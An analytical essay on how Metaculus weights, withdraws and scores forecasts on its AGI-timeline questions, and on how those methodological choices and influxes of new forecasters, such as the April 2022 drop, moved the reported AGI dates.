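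These larger samples also include the AI questions. The outcomes of the AI questions are correlated, because a year of fast progress can resolve a dozen of them in the same direction. Sixty-four AI questions may therefore provide no more information than twenty or thirty unrelated ones.

Kairosis also uses Metaculus questions but compares different weights. The Good Judgment Project data comes from a separate tournament with its own forecasters, so studies that use it can provide more independent evidence about weighting in general.

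### From resolved questions to an open AGI date

In the 2026 figures, the median date for the first general AI system was about four years away. The closest comparisons in the track record are forecasts made three years before resolution, on 57 questions, and five years before, on 8 questions. Nearly all the evidence for giving recent forecasts more weight comes from shorter-term questions, on which old forecasts become outdated partly because a deadline is approaching.

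As long as AGI hasn't arrived, testing the AGI forecasts on dates that have already passed always favours the aggregate with the later dates, even one that puts AGI centuries away. In December 2024, for example, the Community Prediction gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by September 2025, and the question was still open that October. Treated as a yes-or-no question that resolved no, this forecast scores 0.0625, worse than the 0.01 an aggregate would have scored by giving 10%. Testing only on date questions that have resolved favours earlier dates instead, as the seven resolved AI questions show. A fair test needs a large set of both resolved and open date questions, and the 41 AI questions are too few to compare two ways of weighting forecasts.

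Even the arrival of AGI would provide little evidence about which aggregation method is more accurate. Suppose AGI arrives in 2031, and one method had given that year an 8% chance while another had given it 4%. The result would favour the first method by 2 to 1. A single yes-or-no question would provide about as much evidence if one person had said 80%, another had said 40%, and the event happened.

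## Old forecasts from inactive users

Someone who forecast on an AGI question in 2020 and never came back may still have a standing forecast, but the Community Prediction gives it hardly any influence. With 1,900 forecasters, the older half of the forecasts have about two millionths of the total weight. That is too little to support the complaint that inactive users are keeping the AGI dates too late. These users probably did expect AGI later than today's visitors do, if TechBullion's headline is right that predictions moved from 2060 to 2033 in six years.

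Suppose the older 950 forecasts give AGI a 30% chance by 2030 and the newer 950 give it 60%. An equally weighted average is 45%, and deleting the older forecasts would raise it to 60%. The recency-weighted average is 60% with or without them. The complaint is therefore valid for any aggregate that weights all forecasts equally, including one that an outside analyst calculates from Metaculus data.

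The complaint is also fair about the number of forecasters shown next to the date, because readers can't tell from it how many of those people have visited in the past year. Metaculus's data include a total number of forecasters for each page and a separate count for each value in the aggregate's history. If the site displays the total, the number could include people who have withdrawn their forecasts.

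On questions with few updates, even the newest forecasts can be old. RyanBeck's (2022) question *What will world real GDP growth per capita be* covers economic growth up to various years, the last about a century away. Eight people forecast on the first sub-question within ten days, but the whole page had only 66 forecasters by March 2025, or about two new people a month after those first ten days. With 66 forecasters, the newest ten have about half the weight. If two people a month joined and nobody else updated, half the weight would be on forecasts up to five months old. This is less of a problem for the AGI questions, which attract far more people.

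*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* describes a test for lag in the aggregates. If forecasters take days or weeks to react to news, the aggregate should keep moving in the same direction, so one day's change should help predict the next. On questions with few predictions, changes tended to reverse instead, probably because single forecasts added noise. The largest questions showed a slight tendency to continue, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1, estimated by eye, so a ten-point rise would typically be followed by a rise of about one point the next day. This lag comes from people who return late. The test would not detect the effect of people who never return, because they could hold an aggregate at the wrong level for years without making its changes predictable.

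### Reaffirming a forecast

In Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, posted on 14 February 2023, christian announced a button for reaffirming forecasts. Users can list the questions they have forecast on, see the value and date of each forecast, sort the list by oldest forecast first, and resubmit a forecast with one click. They could already enter the same forecast again by hand, but on a date question this meant re-entering a whole curve.

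Metaculus told users that reaffirming a forecast had no effect on their own scores but should improve the aggregates, because the Community Prediction and the Metaculus Prediction both gave recent forecasts more weight. The Metaculus Prediction, since retired, also used track records. Reaffirming can now affect a user's score, because forecasts can expire and stop earning points unless the user reaffirms them.

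Forecasters whose opinion about AGI hasn't changed should still move probability off dates that have passed. If someone reaffirmed an old curve with 10% of its probability in the past, it would become the newest forecast but still include those impossible dates. If the newest 59 forecasters all did this, five percentage points of the pooled probability would lie in the past. Forecasts reaffirmed without thought could therefore distort an AGI date more than abandoned ones.

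### Withdrawing by hand

Users could withdraw forecasts by 4 February 2025 at the latest. In a review published that day, Metaculus recommended this to people who didn't want "to be on the hook to update them". Metaculus shows the effect with Alex, Bailey and Cedar, who forecast on a question that is open for five days and resolves yes:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
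| Alex | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bailey | 60% | 60% | 60% | withdrawn | withdrawn |
| Cedar | not yet joined | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Community Prediction | 70% | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Bailey's Peer score | −6 | +8 | +8 | 0 | 0 |

When Bailey withdraws after the third day, the Community Prediction changes from then on, but its earlier values stay the same. If a thousand people withdrew from an AGI question today, the graph would still show the dates Metaculus reported while their forecasts counted.

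Bailey keeps the 10 Peer points from the first three days. Staying would have earned another 8 points on each of the last two days, because the other forecasts were the same as on days 2 and 3. If the question had resolved no, staying would have made no difference to Bailey's Peer score. In this example, withdrawing can lose Bailey points but can't gain any. Withdrawing makes sense for people who expect to do worse than everyone else, but forecasters who have stopped following a topic may not realise that they would.

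### Automatic withdrawal

By default, Metaculus automatically withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user updates or reaffirms it. The user gets an email beforehand and can restore the forecast later, but earns no points for the time it was withdrawn. Metaculus says this reduces the effect of stale forecasts on the user's accuracy and the Community Prediction.

Auto-withdrawal existed by June 2025, but its starting date is unclear. Metaculus's *News* lists a notice from 18 June 2025 called "Important Updates to Prediction Auto-withdrawal", and the word "updates" suggests an earlier version. Metaculus's FAQ doesn't explain how the rule treated forecasts made before it began. The countdown to withdrawal could have started when users made those forecasts or when the feature launched, or Metaculus could have exempted them.

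For the AGI questions, this makes no difference yet. Both questions have a lifetime of almost 180 years, so a forecast lasts almost 18 years by default:

| Question | Opened | Closes | Default expiry | First possible expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 18 January 2020 | 1 January 2200 | 18.0 years | January 2038 |
| First general AI system | 23 August 2020 | 24 December 2199 | 17.9 years | July 2038 |
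| World GDP growth (whole page) | 19 October 2022 | 1 January 2123 | 10.0 years | October 2032 |
| A one-year question | | | 36.5 days | |

The default can't have removed any AGI forecasts by 2026, even if Metaculus counted from the day each person forecast. In the 2026 figures, the upper quartile for the arrival of the first general AI system was October 2036. So the forecasters put the chance that the system will arrive before the default removes anyone's forecast about it at better than 75%.

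Forecasts last 18 years because of the question's closing date, which has little to do with how quickly opinions about AGI go out of date. If the same question closed at the start of 2050, forecasts would last just under three years, and by late 2026 the rule could have removed everyone who hadn't returned since 2023. The GDP page shows how much the choice of lifetime matters. Its first sub-question closed at the start of 2024, after 439 days. If automatic withdrawal had existed then and applied to each sub-question separately, a forecast on that sub-question would have expired after 44 days, while a forecast on a sub-question open until 2123 would last ten years.

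Users can change the percentage in their account settings, but the setting works poorly for people who forecast on both short and long questions. To make an AGI forecast expire after one year, a user would have to set it to about 0.56%, if the site allows that. With the same setting, their forecast on a one-year question would expire after two days.

The number of forecasters on the general AI question rose from 1,437 in December 2024 to about 1,900 in 2026. This is only weak evidence that the rule removed few or no forecasters, because the displayed number may include people who have withdrawn. The counts in the aggregate's history would be a better check.

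### If most of the old forecasts disappeared

Suppose Metaculus did remove the oldest 1,400 of 1,900 forecasts, perhaps by setting a fixed limit of a year or two. Under the e^√n formula, the other 500 would share the weight differently:

| | 1,900 standing forecasts | 500 standing forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the newest forecast | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Share of the newest 59 | 50% | 76% |
| Newest forecasts needed for half the weight | 59 | 30 |
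| Effective sample size | 168 | 84 |

The 1,400 forecasts held less than 0.2% of the weight, but without them 30 people would have as much influence as 59 did before. Removing them would halve the effective sample size, which would make random error in a weighted average about 40% larger.

This could move the AGI date even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose the newest 59 people put the chance of AGI by the current median date ten percentage points higher than everyone else does. Raising their share of the weight from 50% to 76% would raise the pooled chance by 2.6 points. That would move the date roughly three to seven months earlier, based on the slopes estimated from the 2026 figures for general AI.

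Removing old forecasts without changing the formula would make the number of forecasters more accurate, but it would also let fewer people determine the date. Metaculus could offset most of this by making the weights less steep. With weights of e^(√n/2), for example, the newest 55 of 500 forecasts would have half of the total weight.

### What silence means

A person who hasn't updated since 2021 may still agree with their forecast, may have changed their mind, or may have forgotten that the question exists. With equal weights, their forecast counts as if they still agreed with it. With recency weights, it has almost no influence on a question with many newer forecasts, regardless of what the person now thinks.

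The Community Prediction can differ greatly from the average current opinion of everyone who has forecast. Suppose 1,400 inactive forecasters gave AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, and 500 active ones now give it 60%. The Community Prediction would be close to 60%, whatever the inactive forecasters now think. The average opinion of the whole group would be 38% if all the inactive forecasters still agree with their old forecasts, 49% if half of them would now say 60%, and 60% if all of them would.

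Metaculus could find out which case is closest by asking a random sample of inactive forecasters what they think now. With 100 answers, it could estimate the share who still agree with their old forecast to within about ten percentage points, although people who reply may differ from those who don't. Reminder emails about automatic withdrawal could provide similar evidence on shorter questions, since some recipients will reaffirm their forecast and others will change it or let it expire. Under the default withdrawal setting, though, nobody will get a reminder about an AGI forecast for more than a decade.

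The aggregate may be more accurate without inactive users' old forecasts, even if those users still agree with them, because active forecasters have probably seen newer evidence. But active forecasters may also overreact to that evidence. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* reports that predictions were less accurate on questions where the aggregate moved more in the second half of the question's life. One commenter said that, taken at face value, this would mean updating makes predictions worse. Another was not surprised that aggregates score badly over a question's life when early and late forecasters disagree. The second explanation is more convincing, because surprising events cause large movements and also make earlier forecasts wrong.

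A comparison of old and new forecasts also has to separate the effect of a forecast's age from the effect of the forecaster's skill. Bosse compared top forecasters with the crowd in *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best*, and a commenter suggested looking only at moments when many people had recently updated. Everyone's forecast would be fresh at those moments, so differences in accuracy would reflect skill. Any gap between fresh and old forecasts from equally skilled people would then be due to age.

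People can also be active on one AGI question and inactive on the other. In the comments on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, one participant warned that Community Predictions on the same topic can be inconsistent because different users forecast on each question. If a major AI release prompted people to update only their forecasts for weakly general AI, the gap between the two dates would change even if they thought both systems had become more likely to arrive soon.

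### Rewards for updating

On most questions, forecasters have a good reason to return, because a better forecast earns more points for as long as the question stays open. The AGI questions award no points until they resolve, and even then the reward for a year of good forecasting would be small. In Metaculus's five-day example, each day counts for a fifth of the score, and a forecaster who holds 80% throughout earns about 70 Baseline points. If the same rule applies over the scheduled lifetime of an AGI question, a year counts for 0.56% of the score, and an equally good year would earn about 0.4 points, compared with 70 on a one-year question.

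An early arrival of AGI would also reduce scores, because forecasters get only the points they have accumulated when a question closes. Metaculus does this to prevent gaming, since awarding points for the days after an early close would reward people for forecasting an early outcome. If the first general AI system arrives on its 2026 median date of 8 November 2030, the question will have been open for 5.7% of its scheduled lifetime, and a forecaster who had been right since the first day would get only about 5.7% of a full score.

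Some people may die before their forecasts are scored. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* pointed out that by 2100 a user will almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus will be gone, or its points will no longer matter to them. AGI could arrive much sooner, but this creates another problem, because forecasters will see their scores only if it does.

A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and doesn't care about points after that can expect the most points by putting all their probability before 2050, because they will be scored in time only if AGI arrives by then. This would double each of their probabilities up to 2050. Their reported median would become the date by which they actually gave AGI a 25% chance, and their updates would keep pulling the aggregate earlier than their real opinion would. Maximising points at the expense of accuracy was called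 a form of defection in another comment in the same discussion. Nobody has shown that forecasters do this on the AGI questions, where the points are probably too few and too distant to motivate many people.

The same weak incentives give people who lose interest little reason to withdraw their forecasts. An abandoned AGI forecast can't lose its owner any points until the question resolves, and it might still earn a few. Curiosity is probably a better motive for returning, and *New Global Notifications Keep You Current*, by christian, announced alerts that appeal to it. Users can ask for a message whenever the Community Prediction moves by at least 10% on any question they have forecast on. The alerts can bring back people who had forgotten an AGI question, but only after other forecasters have moved the aggregate.

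## How far the choices moved the AGI dates

In early July 2022, Metaculus's two aggregates probably differed by about 15 months on the date of weakly general AI. The Community Prediction gave March 2029, and the Metaculus Prediction seems to have given June 2030. This comparison relies on some inference, but it is the closest thing to a published same-day comparison of the two on either AGI question.

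The first date comes from the New Savanna blog post *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), which gives Metaculus's date for weakly general AI as 5 March 2029 on 22 June and 21 March 2029 on 3 July. The date was therefore probably still in March 2029 on 1 July.

The second comes from a question Metaculus asked about its own forecasts, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), which resolved as June 2030. "Top forecasters" most likely means the Metaculus Prediction, the aggregate that favoured people with good track records. The forecasts were almost certainly for the question on weakly general AI, because Metaculus asked about them in July 2020, more than five weeks before it opened the question on the first general AI system.

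If this reading is right, the Metaculus Prediction's weights and corrections made the date later. Extremising each year's probability would have made it earlier, so either Metaculus used another method or something else outweighed that effect. The 15-month difference was small in terms of probability, at about three to five percentage points, because the pooled curve in April 2022 rose by only two to four points a year around the median.

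The Aggregation Explorer should have more pairs for the AGI questions, up to November 2024, but nobody seems to have published them.

### Equal weights

No AGI date calculated with equal weights seems to survive. Metaculus's API had a field for such a date until the October 2024 rewrite. The saved forecasts can still be used to estimate it roughly.

In July 2025 Metaculus showed a median of 2 May 2027 for weakly general AI, with 1,663 forecasters. About 298 of them, or 18%, had joined by early April 2022, when the pooled curve gave a chance of a little under 20% by spring 2027. If those 298 never updated, their average forecast matched the April 2022 curve, and later forecasters agreed on average with the July 2025 curve, an equally weighted curve would have reached only about 44% by May 2027. Its median would have been four to eight months later than the one Metaculus showed.

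The true gap was probably smaller, because many early forecasters later updated their forecasts. According to Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI*, 497 people had made 1,540 forecasts on the question by June 2022, about three each.

The weights matter more just after a rush of new forecasters. In the month to 12 April 2022, 70 people joined the same question and the date fell by six years, to 2036. The newest 70 of 354 forecasts have 88% of the weight under Metaculus's formula but 20% with equal weights. If the newcomers caused the whole fall, the date would have fallen by about a year and a half with equal weights, a difference of about four and a half years. If existing forecasters also updated, the difference was smaller.

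Pairs are easy to find for medians and quartiles. In *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines*, Gaensbauer (2022) asked what dates people worried about AI had in mind, and a reader replied on 20 April with the quartiles for both AGI questions. Later figures come from saved Metaculus pages, including the August 2025 page for the first general AI system.

| Comparison | Question | When | Dates | Gap |
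|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction and Metaculus Prediction | Weakly general AI | 1–3 July 2022 | March 2029 and June 2030 (partly inferred) | 15 months |
| Recency weights and equal weights | Weakly general AI | 12 April 2022 | 2036 and up to about 2040 (estimate) | Up to 4½ years |
| Recency weights and equal weights | Weakly general AI | July 2025 | May 2027 and late 2027 (estimate) | Up to 4–8 months |
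| Median and quartiles | Weakly general AI | 20 April 2022 | 2032; 2026 and 2044 | 6 years before, 12 after |
| Median and quartiles | First general AI system | 20 April 2022 | 2045; 2032 and 2067 | 13 years before, 22 after |
| Median and quartiles | Weakly general AI | July 2025 | May 2027; December 2025 and May 2030 | 16 months before, 3 years after |
| Median and quartiles | First general AI system | August 2025 | July 2032; November 2027 and December 2041 | 4 years 8 months before, 9 years 5 months after |
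| The two questions' medians | Both | 20 April 2022 | 2032 and 2045 | 13 years |
| The two questions' medians | Both | August 2025 | April 2027 and July 2032 | 5 years 3 months |

The choice of question and quartile changed the reported AGI date more than Metaculus's weighting of forecasters did. On 20 April 2022, a writer could have reported 2026 from one AGI question or 2067 from the other, both quartiles of a Community Prediction. Track-record weights probably moved the date by about a year, and recency weights by less than that in a normal month.

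### April 2022

The date for weakly general AI was already volatile before it fell in April 2022. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) pointed out that it had been as early as 2032 in August 2020 and as late as 2047 in October 2021.

In early April 2022, researchers published several striking results within days of each other, including Google's language model PaLM. A user of the LessWrong forum responded with *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The user saw a more than 30% chance that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away, and urged the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to act. The user soon withdrew the call as "rash and ill-conceived".

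One reader objected that Metaculus predictions had hardly changed despite the new papers. Another comment cited the √N rule to correct an earlier explanation that a moving average of experts might take months to catch up on such a popular question. With 298 forecasters, about 17 new forecasts would be enough (the comment rounded up to 18). Almost that many had come in over the past week, and the median had already gone from 2043 to 2039.

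The newest 17 of 298 forecasts have about 41% of the weight. The pooled curve was rising roughly two points a year in the 2030s, so a four-year shift means that the chance of arrival by 2039 rose by eight or nine points. To cause this, those 17 forecasts must have put that chance about 20 points higher, on average, than the earlier pool did.

Others in the discussion thought it didn't mean much when a Metaculus date failed to move. Only three comments had appeared on the question in the past month, which suggested that few people were thinking much about it. Another participant, a professor working on AI, argued that the papers would have surprised regular forecasters less than other people, so the date might already have partly accounted for such progress. At the time, the pooled forecast put the chance of weakly general AI by spring 2025 at more than 10%.

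The date kept falling. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) called it the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

| 2022 | Median date for weakly general AI | Forecasters | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2 April | 2043 | | *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership* |
| Around 9 April | 2039 | 298 | *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership* |
| 12 April | 2036 | 354 | Leong and commenters |
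| 18 April | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 April, about 2 p.m. | November 2032 | | New Savanna |
| 19 April, 4:42 p.m. | 14 June 2032 | | New Savanna |
| 20 April, 5:34 a.m. | 6 February 2032 | | New Savanna |
| 21 April | 30 January 2032 | | New Savanna |
| June | October 2028 | 497 | Transpolitica |
| 19 June | 9 January 2029 | | New Savanna |
| 9 December | 30 October 2027 | | New Savanna |

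On the afternoon of 19 April, the date moved about five months in under three hours, which one forecaster could have caused. With about 354 forecasters, the newest forecast has 2.8% of the weight. Someone certain that weakly general AI would arrive before the current median would have raised the pooled chance of that by 1.4 percentage points, enough to move the date four to eight months earlier.

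### News or noise

Leong called the fall to 2036 a "massive update", said the recent papers had probably caused it, and concluded that people should prepare for AGI to arrive soon. A commenter warned against reading so much into the fall, because the criteria consist of four tasks that AI had almost solved, and a system that met them still couldn't automate all human work.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, linked the fall to three developments: PaLM, the image generator DALL-E 2, and Chinchilla, a paper on training language models more efficiently. But he doubted they were more important than earlier advances such as GPT-3. The expected wait for AGI had halved, from about 20 years to about 10, and he could think of four or five equally exciting developments in the past decade. If each of those had also justified halving the wait, together they would have cut it to a sixteenth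 or less.

His other explanation was an information cascade, in which people copy each other's conclusions without adding evidence of their own. Many Metaculus AI forecasters read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had published a very pessimistic post that month. The post contained little new about when AGI would arrive, but it alarmed many readers, and Alexander didn't know whether such alarm moves forecasts.

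Commenters on Leong's post asked whose forecasts had moved the date. The number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and by one count 60 people had joined within a few days. Basil Halperin asked whether earlier forecasters had changed their minds or whether people who already expected AGI soon had started forecasting, which he called a possible "composition bias". He thought both would be equally informative in a real-money market, where newcomers have to risk money, unlike on Metaculus. The reader who gave the quartiles on 20 April also advised taking the influx into account.

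Yudkowsky objected that the forecasters were slow to update. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* quotes him describing such updates as "excruciatingly predictable". If forecasters can tell that next year's date will be earlier, they should move it now, so a date that only moves one way is a bad sign. But the forecast date rose by about 15 years between August 2020 and October 2021 before it started to fall. The post objects that Yudkowsky had never published a probability distribution, so nobody could check whether he would have done better.

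He also wondered whether Metaculus could forecast its own future forecast. It had been trying since July 2020, with the question about what top forecasters would expect on 1 July 2022. When forecasting closed on 26 April 2022, the aggregate had a median of May 2035 and a lower quartile of May 2031. The answer, June 2030, was earlier than both. By late April the Community Prediction for weakly general AI was already around the start of 2032, so the aggregate was probably out of date when forecasting closed. Only 81 people had forecast on the question, and the most recent 11 or so forecasts had half the weight.

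The April fall in the date for weakly general AI lasted. No later reading from 2022 returned to the 2030s, and by 2023 the date was January 2026, compared with October 2042 about a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. A brief panic would probably have faded as calmer forecasters returned, but a lasting change in who forecasts on the question would have kept the date early, so the later dates can't settle whether Halperin's suspicion was right.

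The forecast for the first general AI system is a better example of noise. It moved from 2045 on 20 April to June 2036 at one point in July, then to July 2043 in September. Nothing published between July and September obviously justified adding seven years.

### Three causes of the same movement

People can change their minds, different people can forecast, or Metaculus can change the rules. The date alone does not reveal which of these happened. When a batch of new forecasts arrives, the pooled chance of AGI by a given date changes by about

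s × (g − F)

where F is the pooled chance before, g is the average chance in the new forecasts, and s is their share of the weight. Newcomers and returning forecasters have the same effect, as long as the returning forecasters' old forecasts had little weight left. A change to the weighting rule works differently, by altering the shares of forecasts that already exist.

We can at least use the number of forecasters to work out how far newcomers alone could have moved the date. The table below applies the formula to four movements, assuming that newcomers made all the new forecasts. The chances are estimates from the quartiles of the saved curves, and the last column is the average forecast the newcomers would have needed to move the date if no existing forecaster had changed their mind.

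| Period | Median date | Newcomers | Their largest possible share of the weight | Pooled chance | Average needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 April 2022, weakly general AI | 2039 to 2036 | 56 | 81% | 44% to 50% by 2036 | 51% |
| Late 2024, weakly general AI | October 2027 to December 2026 | 31 | 33% | 41% to 50% by December 2026 | 68% |
| December 2024 to February 2025, first general AI system | January 2032 to April 2030 | 62 | 56% | 42% to 50% by April 2030 | 56% |
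| February to August 2025, first general AI system | April 2030 to July 2032 | 242 | 95% | 50% to 40% by April 2030 | 40% |

Newcomers alone could have moved the date in April 2022 if they put the chance of AGI by 2036 just seven percentage points higher than earlier forecasters did. People who joined because of exciting AI news could easily differ by that much, so the date could have moved without anyone changing their mind. The 2025 changes in the general AI date would have required differences of 10 to 14 points, which also seems plausible.

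The late 2024 fall is harder to explain by newcomers alone. To cause it by themselves, the 31 people who joined would have needed to give weakly general AI a 68% chance of arriving by December 2026, while the earlier pool gave it 41%. More likely, existing forecasters also updated.

These figures don't show that newcomers caused the other three movements. In the first two and a half years of the weakly general AI question, forecasters made about two updates for every first forecast. If that ratio also held in April 2022, returning forecasters had a good part of the weight too. Metaculus could settle this by measuring how much of each movement came from newcomers and how much from returning forecasters.

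### Jumps at rule changes

Forecasters were already citing the √N rule in April 2022, but the October 2024 rewrite could still have changed the dates if the new code had implemented the formula differently.

A Metaculus page for the first general AI system gives a date of 29 November 2031, based on 1,421 forecasters. The page probably dates from shortly after the rewrite, since it has the same layout as the page for *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, which had a banner announcing that the rewrite was live. By December 2024 the date had barely moved, to January 2032. Over roughly the same period, the date for weakly general AI moved ten months earlier. A change to the pooling rule would have affected both questions at once, and probably would not have left one almost unchanged.

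No saved date from the weeks just before the rewrite seems to survive, so the AGI date could have jumped on the day of the rewrite. The rewrite also made jumps harder to find, because the API fields that christian listed as removed included two that showed how far and in which direction a prediction had moved over the past week.

Between February and August 2025, the saved date for the first general AI system moved 27 months later, from April 2030 to July 2032. Automatic withdrawal existed by June and may have contributed, although no forecast on this question should expire by default for almost 18 years. The number of forecasters also rose from 1,499 to 1,741 in those months. The date for weakly general AI moved only five months later between December 2024 and July 2025.

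A small jump would be almost impossible to detect anyway. Longterm Wiki recorded a date of April 2033 for the first general AI system on 26 February 2026, and September 2032 on 15 March. The date moved seven months in 17 days with no known rule change. At the slopes estimated above, four to ten new forecasters who were certain of an earlier date would have been enough to move it that far.

### The dates since late 2024

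The recent saved dates give a sense of scale:

| Copy from | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
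| 2026, after mid-May | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The last two rows date from within about three months of each other, and it isn't clear which is earlier. Their forecasts differ by almost a year for weakly general AI and by almost two years for the first general AI system. A change of only about 11 percentage points in the pooled chance would produce even the larger difference. If the newest 59 forecasters had half the weight, they would have to disagree with the rest by about 22 points to cause that change. The larger difference exceeds the 15 months that probably separated the two aggregates in July 2022.

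*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* presents the move from 2030 to 2033 during 2025 as an example of forecasters postponing their predictions when AGI fails to appear. The shift looks bigger than it was because it is measured from February, when Metaculus showed an unusually early date. Metaculus showed January 2032 in December 2024 and June 2033 in late October 2025, a move of 17 months, compared with 38 months when measured from February.

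The accusation also assumes that the same people moved the date. Since 242 people joined between February and August, new forecasters could have had up to 95% of the weight by August. Some of those who said 2030 may still have been forecasting it but had almost no influence on the aggregate.

Dates should also become later because time passes without AGI. On the pooled curve in July 2025, weakly general AI had a 25% chance of arriving before 28 December 2025. A forecaster who agreed with that curve, and had learned only that the event hadn't happened by the end of the year, should have moved their median to the date at which the old curve reached 62.5%, around the middle of 2028. The same calculation for July 2026 gives the first half of 2029.

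Metaculus's date in July 2026 was August 2028, which is earlier than that. The date had moved 16 months later in 11 months, but the forecasts had, if anything, become more optimistic than the passage of time alone would imply. This estimate is rough because it depends on the shape of the curve between the quartiles. It also assumes that all the forecasters agreed the event hadn't happened, and some may not have.
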